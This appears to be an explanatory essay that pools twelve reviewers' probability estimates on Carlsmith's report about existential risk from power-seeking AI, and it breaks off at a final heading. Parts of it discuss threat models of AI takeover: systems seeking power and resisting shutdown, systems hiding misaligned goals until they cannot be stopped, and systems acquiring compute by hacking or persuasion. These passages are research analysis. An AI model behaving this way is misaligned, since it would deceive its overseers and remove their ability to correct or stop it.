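# Pooling the reviewers' probabilities on the power-seeking AI risk report

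## The six-step argument and the reviews it drew

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that people build artificial agents more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and never regain a say over humanity's future. In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated this risk at about 5% by 2070 in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He split the case into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six together. Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve of those reviews are public, and their final probabilities range from 0.00002% to above 77%. Pooling the twelve from the public spreadsheet of answers gives about 17% with a plain average, 3% with the median and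 1% with an average of the odds.

The phrase "power-seeking" narrows the worry to AI systems that try to gain power. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any objective, so a capable agent with the wrong objective has a reason to acquire them and to work against the people trying to correct it. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, spreads without trying to, as Carlsmith told a student audience in March 2022 (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). Carlsmith's estimate leaves out other ways AI could end badly, such as a dictator using obedient systems to take over, or a misaligned system that does terrible harm without seeking power.

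### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or political strategy, and persuasion. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model covers the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or stopped people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model is limited to the Go board.

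Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he accepts that some systems above it would not be very threatening. A high probability for the first premise is therefore less alarming than it may look.

The premises, in the report's order and close to its wording, with the short names that the reviewers' spreadsheet uses:

1. Timelines: by 2070, it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
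2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build APS systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to develop APS systems that would be "practically PS-aligned" in use than to develop ones that would not be, but that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".
4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, say with more than $1 trillion of damage between them (in 2021 dollars).
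5. Disempowerment: some of this misaligned power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe.

In the argument, "incentives" include incentives to accept side effects. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, whatever buyers would prefer. "Misaligned" behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. Carlsmith's example is an employee who cleverly steals from the company, as opposed to one who fails at the job by giving a bad presentation. A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it actually receives, even if it would be dangerous in situations that never arise. The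 third premise therefore compares the difficulty of two engineering problems, and someone who thinks perfect alignment is hopeless can still give the premise a low probability.

The trillion-dollar threshold marks where failures become serious on a world scale. Carlsmith puts Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, Chernobyl at about $770 billion, and the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction is one example, and permanent loss of control may be another.

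He chose 2070 to remind readers that they or their children should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Because of this cutoff, a reviewer who expects APS systems to arrive in 2090 and be lethal would still give a low probability.

### Multiplying Carlsmith's figures

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another has happened. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, and the bus is late on half of all rainy days, the chance of rain and a late bus is 30% × 50% = 15%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the vertical bar means "given". A chain of six steps works the same way, and each probability must be conditional on all the steps before it. The steps don't need to be independent.

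These are Carlsmith's six figures; the last column is simple arithmetic on them.

| Premise | Probability, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for Disempowerment is the chance that AI disempowers humanity if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance. In the chain, the probability of reaching that level of damage is 13.5%.

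The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On Alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an APS system with no tendency towards misaligned power-seeking. He was much less sure it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. Training might remove most of the visible tendency, ordinary testing should catch many failures, and companies would face backlash, regulation and liability for releasing a doubtful system. A system could pass those checks by pretending to be aligned, which he thought possible but "a fairly specific behavior", and one that developers would be watching for. On Disempowerment, he saw a very large gap between damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas and the end of human control. He thought the world would have room to react in between, though things would look dire by that stage.

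The 65% for Timelines is his own forecast, informed by Open Philanthropy's earlier investigations, and he encouraged readers to put in their own number. He gave Incentives 80% to allow for the chance that collections of specialised tools, none of them planning agents, will do the valuable work instead. He gave High-impact failures 65%. The premise before it already assumes that flawed but tempting systems are within easy reach, which raises the figure, but he expected smaller accidents to give warning first, which lowers it. He gave Catastrophe 95% but said he had not thought about it very much.

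Because the total is a product, it changes in proportion to each factor. Raising Alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%. Moderate changes to several premises at once have a much larger effect. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end settings for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He did not list the settings, but six factors of 32% multiply to roughly the lower figure and six of 86% to roughly the higher one. He added that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient at the time.

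He regarded the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In an appendix, he also tried a version with three premises, 65% × 35% × 20%, which comes to 4.6%, close to the six-premise result. The agreement is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps, and whether long chains of premises lower everybody's estimates is a separate dispute.

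In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the version of the report released the following month, gives the new total in a note but keeps the old premise figures, which multiply to 5%. He gave no revised figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which step he changed his mind about. Doubling either of the 40% figures would be enough, and so would raising Timelines to 90% and both 40% figures to 50%, which gives 11.1%, but these revisions would imply quite different things about AI.

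### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing small probabilities, and one of the ways of combining the reviewers' answers uses odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20% has log-odds of ln 0.25, or about −1.39, while 50% has log-odds of zero and 80% has about +1.39. The scale spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%. For example, 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but their log-odds are −6.91 and −4.60, about as far apart as the log-odds of 1% and 9%.

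Carlsmith's 5% is close to the bottom of his range of 0.1% to 40% in percentage points, but nearer the top in log-odds, where the low end is −6.91, the product of his six probabilities is −2.92 and the high end is −0.41. Averages taken on the two scales can differ widely, and the reviewers' answers are much more spread out than Carlsmith's range.

### How the reviews came about

Carlsmith (2021) announced the draft on 28 April 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, as part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project. He said that it gave his rough, personal views, not the institution's. Open Philanthropy then collected reviews on a standard form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. It told reviewers that short answers would do and asked them for rough subjective probabilities where a question called for them. It planned to share the answers with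 Carlsmith by default so that he could improve the next version, and it invited reviewers to send anything private separately.

Reviewers had Carlsmith's six numbers available before they settled on their own. Their answers still have some value as second opinions, but the twelve forecasts are not independent, because they all drew on the same report, steps and example figures. Carlsmith also warned that he had not made the premises precise enough for something like a prediction market, and that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment was less ambiguous, which is a reason to compare the reviewers' final probabilities before their answers to each step.

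*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), published on 16 December 2021, collects the reviews whose writers agreed to make them public, with Carlsmith's replies to some of them. He added Eli Lifland's review on 14 October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's on 10 July 2023. The other ten reviews are by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, David Wallace, and two anonymous reviewers (a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist). An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. In October 2023 Carlsmith added answers from 21 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) recruited by the company Good Judgment.

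Very little is public about how Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers. Carlsmith writes only that it solicited reviews "from various sources". He gives no selection rule and does not say how many people declined. The twelve are the people Open Philanthropy asked who agreed to write a review and then consented to its publication, so their average is not an estimate of what AI researchers, philosophers, or any other defined group believes. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Carlsmith said in the report that the people he talked to most about these issues were heavily selected for being concerned about them, but one reviewer answered 0.00002%, so the reviewers were not all worried.

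The reviewers also answered at different times. Aschenbrenner's completed form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), is dated 10 August 2021, four months before it appeared. Levinstein's review became public almost two years after that date, and by then Carlsmith had roughly doubled his own estimate.

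## What the twelve reviewers answered

The public spreadsheet gives each reviewer's probability for each premise and their final probability. The table below repeats those figures, sorted by final probability. The chain product in the last column is calculated from each row and does not come from the spreadsheet.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Final probability | Chain product |
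|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (possibly >0.99%) | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% | none |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% | 1.7% (five premises) |
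| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 43.5% |
| Soares | 85% | none | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three premises together | – | – | >77% | 76.7% |
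| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |

The highest final probability is nearly four million times the lowest. Seven of the reviewers' final probabilities are below Carlsmith's 5% and five are above it. Only Tarsney's and Nanda's are within a factor of two of his.

### Bounds, gaps and totals that don't match

Ten of the twelve reviewers gave estimates of the final probability, while Anonymous 2 gave only an upper limit and Soares only a lower one. The reviewers may also have answered different questions. On its form, Open Philanthropy asked for the probability of existential catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true", which must equal the product of the six premise figures. The spreadsheet heading is broader, covering the overall probability of doom by 2070, with a note that reviewers did not necessarily calculate it from the premises.

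Eight reviewers' chain products match their final probabilities to within rounding or a fraction of a percentage point. Some of these reviewers got their final probabilities by multiplying their premise figures, so the final probabilities are not an independent check on those figures. Garfinkel wrote that his answers "imply" 0.4%, and Lifland set out the whole multiplication. Lifland also gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, whether or not it followed the six steps, which the spreadsheet records in brackets beside the 30%.

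Kokotajlo's final probability of 65% is 21.5 percentage points above his chain product. To get 65% from the chain without changing his Timelines figure, he would have needed about 97% on each of the other five premises. His listed objections include a worry that splitting a claim into many stages lowers the answer, which would explain why he didn't treat his own product as binding. They also include an argument that anyone who defers even a little to the most pessimistic people should end up with a higher number. Such deference could raise the total without changing any particular premise.

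Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, answered the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix. His probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to about 77%, which he called a bit too low, partly because catastrophe could arrive by routes outside the three premises, for instance if somebody released a dangerous system by accident. He then tried the six-premise version off the cuff, with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and got about 69%. He also replaced APS systems with his own category, roughly AI that can reason deeply enough to reach technologies such as lethal nanomachines. He expected the two categories to overlap, but said the swap might account for some of his disagreement with Carlsmith.

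Wallace gave no figure for Catastrophe. His other five probabilities multiply to 1.7%, so his final 2% is consistent with treating permanent loss of control as certain, or nearly certain, to be catastrophic.

Anonymous 2's answers are the hardest to interpret. The reviewer gave no figure for Alignment difficulty, and the written review leaves it unclear whether Timelines is above 99% or above 0.99%. Read as a conditional probability, the Catastrophe answer means that permanently disempowering nearly everyone would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. Hardly anybody believes that, and a note beside the answer in the spreadsheet suggests a possible misreading. The reviewer may have been giving the overall chance of catastrophe. With Carlsmith's 95% in place of that answer, and up to 100% for Alignment difficulty, the other answers show only that the total is below about 0.5%,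 which is nearly five hundred times the reviewer's stated limit. The stated limit is still the best guide to what Anonymous 2 believed, but the individual answers don't independently support it.

### The premises behind the spread

Dividing each reviewer's figures by Carlsmith's shows which premises move that reviewer away from his 5%. In the next table, ÷400 means one four-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure, ×2 means double, and a dash means no difference to one decimal place. The entries are calculated from the spreadsheet, except for Soares's row, which uses his off-the-cuff six-premise figures. Anonymous 2 left too many gaps to include.

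| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | ×1.2 | ÷4 | ÷400 | ÷2.2 | ÷80 | – | ÷233,000 |
| Garfinkel | ÷2.2 | – | ÷2.7 | ÷1.3 | ÷1.3 | ÷1.3 | ÷12.7 |
| Aschenbrenner | ÷2.6 | – | – | – | ÷2 | ÷1.9 | ÷9.9 |
| Wallace | ÷6.5 | – | ÷1.3 | ×1.5 | ×1.9 | no figure | ÷3.2 (five premises) |
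| Anonymous 1 | ×1.4 | ÷1.6 | ×2 | ÷6.5 | ×2.3 | ÷1.4 | ÷2.3 |
| Tarsney | ÷1.2 | – | ×1.3 | ÷1.6 | ×1.3 | ÷1.2 | ÷1.5 |
| Nanda | – | ÷1.6 | ×1.8 | – | ×1.6 | – | ×1.7 |
| Levinstein | ×1.2 | ÷1.2 | ×1.6 | ×1.2 | ×1.3 | ÷1.1 | ×2.2 |
| Lifland | – | ×1.1 | ×1.9 | ×1.4 | ×2 | – | ×5.8 |
| Kokotajlo | ×1.2 | ×1.1 | ×1.9 | ×1.4 | ×2.4 | – | ×8.5 |
| Soares | ×1.3 | ×1.3 | ×2.3 | ×1.5 | ×2.4 | ×1.1 | ×13.4 |

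Thorstad's total is low mainly because of two answers, 0.1% on Alignment difficulty and 0.5% on Disempowerment. Compared with Carlsmith's figures, these two lower the total by a factor of 32,000, and his other four answers lower it by a further factor of about seven. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and his own for the rest, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%, slightly above Aschenbrenner's.

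Nobody could have moved nearly as far upward. Probabilities stop at 100%, so even answering 100% at all six steps would multiply Carlsmith's total by only 19.5. One very low answer is enough to bring a total close to zero, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares had to be more worried than Carlsmith at most of the steps to reach their higher totals.

Reviewers most often gave higher figures than Carlsmith on his two lowest estimates, 40% each for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment. Counting Soares's off-the-cuff figures, seven of the eleven who answered on Alignment difficulty went above 40%, as did eight of the twelve on Disempowerment. Most of the reviewers' final probabilities are still below his, because several of the same people gave much lower figures for other premises.

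Wallace and Anonymous 1 both reached a final probability of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave 10% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 and 95% to high-impact failures if the earlier premises hold. Anonymous 1 gave 90% and 10%, respectively. If APS systems became feasible next year, Wallace's remaining figures would imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment by 2070, and those from Anonymous 1 would imply a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure for catastrophe in that situation is about 8%. Wallace's low final probability therefore reflects his doubt that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, rather than a belief that they would be safe.

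High-impact failures and Disempowerment are easier to compare as a pair. Garfinkel found them hard to judge separately because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a leaked pathogen or years of slower growth, some of which would be far more frightening than others. He would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly. The product of the two probabilities is 26% for Carlsmith and 9% for Anonymous 1. These differ by a factor of 2.9, compared with 6.5 on High-impact failures alone, because Anonymous 1 expected few failures of that size but thought any that occurred would almost certainly end in disempowerment. The product is 40% for both Nanda and Levinstein, a little over 70% for Wallace and Lifland, and 86% for Kokotajlo.

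### Whether training would produce power-seeking

Carlsmith's third premise depends heavily on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different objectives tend to seek the same useful things, including power. Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a more positive argument for it. In 2023 he distinguished the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will try to get power. He regarded the first as nearly trivial for sophisticated agents. A toddler or a toad would also be better placed to get what it wants if it controlled more resources, but it doesn't follow that toads are disposed to disempower humanity. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) sets out five challenges to mathematical results meant to support instrumental convergence. One of the models it examines is by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, the reviewer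 at the opposite end of the table from Thorstad.

The distinction is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't justify 0.1% by itself. Someone who finds an argument unsupported would normally return to what they believed before reading it. Answering 0.1% requires near-certainty that safe systems will not be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, even granting that APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. Thorstad gave some other premises high probabilities, including 75% for Timelines, which was more than Carlsmith gave, and 98% for Catastrophe.

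Garfinkel gave the same premise 15% and argued for that figure at length in his answers to Open Philanthropy. He accepted that for most conceivable objectives, the best possible plan would involve harmful grabs for power, but he doubted that this reveals much about the systems people would actually train. For example, developers might punish an AI system whenever it does anything close to violence, and also whenever it walks through the one fire exit in its training environment. In a new building, it might use a different fire exit and still refuse to hurt anyone. Such a system would be misaligned without being power-seeking, and Garfinkel saw nothing implausible about it.

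Garfinkel also argued that human feedback could turn a harmless personal assistant into a competent world conqueror by small steps only if people kept rewarding worse and worse conduct along the way, such as clumsy attempts at conquest and minor acts of violence. They would have to be wrong very consistently and for a long time. He thought it an open question whether an AI catastrophe is more like a plane crash, which is a natural failure for the technology, or like exploding trousers, which no sensible way of making trousers would produce.

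Carlsmith replied that he worried more about training that rewards good behaviour done for bad reasons than about training that rewards visibly bad behaviour. Training might first give a system an objective such as learning as much science as possible. If the system can plan and understands its situation, it may then see that it will learn more in the long run by behaving well until nobody can stop it. The feedback would reinforce this hidden reasoning along with the good behaviour. He said he would feel much better if he knew this would never happen. He also agreed that it may be fairly easy to train a dislike of power-seeking into systems whose objectives are flawed in other ways, which was one of his main sources of optimism. But he was unsure whether the dislike would survive as systems became more capable, since a system trained never to murder people might, for example, freeze them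 instead.

If systems can hide their reasons in this way, Garfinkel's argument from distance is much weaker, because the intermediate steps would happen unobserved inside the system. He accepted part of this. He thought planning might make dangerous changes harder to spot, especially if developers hadn't realised the system was planning, and said he felt fairly confused about how much it mattered. His 15% is low compared with Carlsmith's 40%, but it still allows a substantial chance that he is wrong.

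Soares focused on the pressures on developers. He thought alignment need not be extraordinarily hard for the premise to hold. It only has to take longer than the time between somebody building the first sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He imagined a team catching its system drawing up plans to kill everyone, and retraining it until the plans stopped appearing, over the protests of colleagues who said that this only hid the problem. He also imagined a team releasing an unsafe system because a government had already taken a copy and was using it recklessly. Carlsmith found the second scenario easy to imagine but expected the first to cause much more alarm. He also doubted that there would be a single moment of deployment. He expected years of work with systems advanced enough to give useful evidence about the problem, with limited releases along the way and increasingly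 capable AI tools to help.

Garfinkel and Soares also read human evolution differently. Soares pointed out that natural selection trained humans hard for reproduction, yet they invented condoms. A training process can evidently select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. Garfinkel noted that evolution often rewarded violence and manipulation. Recalling high-end estimates of violent death in prehistory, he reckoned that people who passed on their genes might have committed an average of about a quarter of a murder each. Developers would almost never reward an AI system for anything comparable, so human power-seeking is weak evidence about what AI training will produce. Both points can be true, because the condom example shows that training can produce the wrong objectives but not how dangerous they will be. Carlsmith did not regard the example as strong evidence about developers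 who deliberately try to avoid the problem, since nobody was trying to avoid it during human evolution.

Carlsmith has since qualified the underlying claim. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he argued that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on systems being able to take over very easily and by many different routes. If takeover is difficult, a system's choice about whether to try is more complicated. This is closer to Thorstad's position that having a use for power is not the same as pursuing it.

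### Whether people could stop it

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. He thought most misalignment would be subtle, but he expected costly accidents about as often as Carlsmith did. He expected people to bring the systems responsible under control, and gave Disempowerment 20%.

He argued to Open Philanthropy that the world already contains powerful agents with bad objectives, and that they keep each other in check. He gave China as an example of a misaligned agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. An APS system would enter a world full of rivals, including many narrower AI systems built for jobs such as cyber defence. It would also need computing hardware, which is vulnerable because navies can intercept shipments of chips and missiles can destroy data centres. He thought a takeover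 would require either a sudden leap in one system's abilities, or many systems that behave perfectly through testing and years of service, persuade opposing militaries to rely on them, and then turn on everyone.

Carlsmith answered that people could lose control to AI systems without any one system winning, for example if several held each other in check while each tried to maximise clicks on a different website. He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in the outcome when humans compete with each other, even though no single human rules the world. The systems wouldn't need to conspire, and they could all be misaligned simply because nobody had worked out how to build aligned ones. He also argued that training uses most of the computing power, and that a finished system could be dangerous with much less, which it could buy, hack into or persuade people to provide.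 He agreed that rivalry between systems would leave humans some room to bargain, and found that mildly comforting.

His reply shows that competition among AI systems is not enough to protect people, but it doesn't show that people would lose. Carlsmith thought that most of the disagreement was over whether humans, with whatever tools they could still trust, would remain competitive. Neither man could measure that, and given how little evidence they had, a twofold difference between their probabilities for this premise seems modest.

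Soares and Kokotajlo gave the same premise 95%. Soares doubted that there is much room between a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage and one able to kill everyone. He expected the usefulness of thinking to rise sharply with its quality, so that a million hours of work by six-year-olds would achieve less than 100,000 hours by trained programmers. He thought development might take only days to pass through the range where accidents are serious but survivable. Carlsmith replied that new technologies usually improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after 1903. But he was sympathetic to the narrower point about damage and said he had been thinking of revising his Disempowerment figure to reflect it. He had made a similar point against Aschenbrenner, noting that an accident frightening enough to halt AI development worldwide, but not severe enough to succeed as a takeover, might require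 an unusually specific level of capability.

They also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that the world would not even ban gain-of-function research, which deliberately makes pathogens more dangerous. AI has far richer defenders than that research does. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the backlash against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He expected research bans and threats of war over large computing clusters if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone contained it. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought such a specific kind of event was unlikely.

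Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic, that societies are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. Regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran human challenge trials in 2020, though the first to do so might have had a vaccine six months sooner. His examples involve products that need a regulator's permission before use, whereas researchers mostly went ahead with gain-of-function work without asking the public. How well societies respond to AI accidents may depend on which of these AI development resembles when they happen, and the reviews don't resolve that question.

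Kokotajlo's reasons were close to those of Soares. He thought there were many ways to get no useful warning, and that civilisation would respond badly even if it got one. Lifland stressed how many people might eventually be able to build power-seeking systems. He thought the six steps led readers to ask whether a particular system would take over, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which no one deploys a system that does. He compared asking the second question to looking for positions in a board game from which one can expect to win. If new developers keep appearing, and any of them can make the fatal mistake, very high probabilities for the later premises may be reasonable even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need to reach a state in which no one deploys such a system. But he resisted planning around good outcomes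 in general, because that would bring in human misuse of obedient AI and every other threat to civilisation. That objection doesn't apply to Lifland's point about the number of developers, which concerns only power-seeking systems.

### Timelines and the value of what would be lost

The reviewers said less about Timelines, even though it explains much of the difference for three of them. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to arrive well after AI that is impressive in other ways, because he thought the long-range planning they need would be much harder to achieve than human-level language ability. He was also more optimistic about the later premises, because the delay would give people more experience and better AI tools. Garfinkel gave 30% without comment. Wallace, who gave 10%, suspected that understanding an AI system's motivations is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system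 at all. If so, developers who understand too little to avoid the fatal mistake will usually be unable to build the system.

Soares gave 85%. He thought the gap between the AI of 1970 and the AI of 2021 was plausibly larger than the remaining gap. Sceptics used to name specific things computers couldn't do, such as recognising images or winning at Go, but he noticed that they now struggled to name comparable obstacles. Carlsmith doubted that impressions of progress can show how much of a problem is left. Neuroscience has also made good progress for more than fifty years, and he found it plausible that less than half the work of emulating a human brain is done. Soares said he would give much better odds of survival if the technology came after 2070, so an earlier date raises his other figures as well as his first.

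The reviewers' probabilities for catastrophe varied least, from 50% to the 100% that Soares gave off the cuff, leaving aside Anonymous 2's doubtful answer. Aschenbrenner gave 50% because he thought people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible objectives and probably win. The systems that do take over would then likely have objectives that are only slightly off, such as maximising GDP, properly understood, while neglecting opera. He added that AI systems might well turn out to have better values than humans, and proposed halving the figure for that reason alone. Garfinkel gave 75%, partly because humans who kept control might enslave AI systems capable of suffering. Tarsney, at 80%, thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios people ought to have handed over power anyway.

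Carlsmith disagreed about what would take over. In his reply to Aschenbrenner's answers to Open Philanthropy, he wrote that if disempowerment happens, it will usually be because people tried to prevent it and failed, so there is no reason to expect only the mild cases to get through. He also saw no reason why training a system to maximise clicks should give it anything like human morality. Forecasts of what AI systems will do could not resolve the part of this dispute that is about ethics.

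Aschenbrenner's last two figures also overlap. His 20% for Disempowerment mostly counted the catastrophic cases, and he said he would have lowered Catastrophe further if Disempowerment had included the milder ones. His 50% for Catastrophe makes sense if it reflects the chance that the systems have better values than ours. A reader who rejects that possibility but accepts his other answers should put Catastrophe close to 100%, which gives a total of about 1%, twice the figure in the table.

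## Three pooled figures and how far one reviewer moves them

A pool is one probability computed from several people's probabilities by a stated rule. The plain average of the twelve reviewers' final probabilities is 16.8%, the median is 2.75%, and pooling by the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.3%. The highest figure is about thirteen times the lowest.

No one seems to have published a pool of the twelve final probabilities using any of these rules, so the pooled figures here are calculated from the public spreadsheet. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, an article about an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, gives the nearest published number, a reviewer median of 9.15%. That figure is based on the reviewers' answers to the six premises, not their final probabilities, and the article doesn't plainly explain the calculation. It can't be the median of the chain products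 in the current spreadsheet, because that median is Tarsney's 3.5% among the nine reviewers who answered all six premises. It more likely comes from taking the median answer to each premise and multiplying those medians.

### The three rules

Suppose n people give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The arithmetic pool A is their plain average:

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the median pool M, rank the probabilities from lowest to highest and take the middle one. With an even number of people, take the average of the middle two. For twelve reviewers this is

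M = (sixth lowest + seventh lowest) / 2

The geometric-odds pool G takes three steps. Convert each probability to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1−pᵢ). Multiply all the odds together and take the nth root, which gives the pooled odds O. Then convert O back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

G = O / (1 + O)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is the same as averaging the log-odds:

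ln O = (ln o₁ + ln o₂ + … + ln oₙ) / n

Suppose one person answers 50% and another 10%. Their arithmetic pool is 30%. Their odds are 1 and 1/9, the square root of the product is 1/3, and the geometric-odds pool is 25%. If the second person now lowers their answer to 0.01%, the arithmetic pool falls only to 25%, but the geometric-odds pool falls to 1%. (With two people, the median pool is the same as the arithmetic pool.)

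Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds gives inconsistent results. For the twelve reviewers, it gives 0.99% for catastrophe and 76.7% for no catastrophe, which add up to 77.7% when they should add up to 100%. Dividing 0.99% by 77.7% fixes the problem and gives 1.3%, the same as the geometric mean of the odds.

### The calculation on the twelve answers

The calculation takes Anonymous 2's upper limit and Soares's lower limit at face value, as 0.001% and 77%.

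| Reviewer | Final probability used | Share of the sum of probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.0% | −15.42 |
| Anonymous 2 | 0.001% | 0.0% | −11.51 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.2% | −5.52 |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.2% | −5.29 |
| Wallace | 2% | 1.0% | −3.89 |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 1.0% | −3.89 |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 1.7% | −3.32 |
| Nanda | 9% | 4.5% | −2.31 |
| Levinstein | 12% | 6.0% | −1.99 |
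| Lifland | 30% | 14.9% | −0.85 |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 32.3% | +0.62 |
| Soares | 77% | 38.2% | +1.21 |

The twelve probabilities add up to 2.014, so their mean is 16.8%. The median is 2.75%, halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest answers, 2% and 3.5%. The log-odds add up to about −52.2, so they average −4.35. This gives pooled odds of e^(−4.35), or about 1 to 77, and a geometric-odds pool of 1.3%.

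No reviewer's answer is very close to the arithmetic pool, which falls between Levinstein's 12% and Lifland's 30%. Nine of the twelve answers are below it. The geometric-odds pool falls between Aschenbrenner's 0.5% and the 2% that Wallace and Anonymous 1 gave, with eight answers above it and four below.

### Comparison with Carlsmith's own figures

Only the median pool is within a factor of two of Carlsmith's original 5%. The arithmetic pool is 3.4 times his figure, and the geometric-odds pool is about a quarter of it. On the log-odds scale, these two are almost equally far from 5%, with the arithmetic pool 1.3 units above and the geometric-odds pool 1.4 below.

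The median's closeness to 5% only weakly supports Carlsmith's estimate. Just two of the twelve reviewers gave probabilities within a factor of two of his. The median is close to 5% because about as many reviewers gave estimates well above his as well below, and that could have happened even if nobody had been near 5%.

The comparison changes with his later estimate of above 10%. If we take that as 10%, the arithmetic pool is 1.7 times his figure and the only one of the three within a factor of two. The median is a little over a quarter of his figure, and the geometric-odds pool is about an eighth. He gave only a lower limit, so he may have meant a higher figure, which would be further from the median and geometric-odds pools. The arithmetic pool would stay within a factor of two up to about 34%.

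### Why the rules disagree

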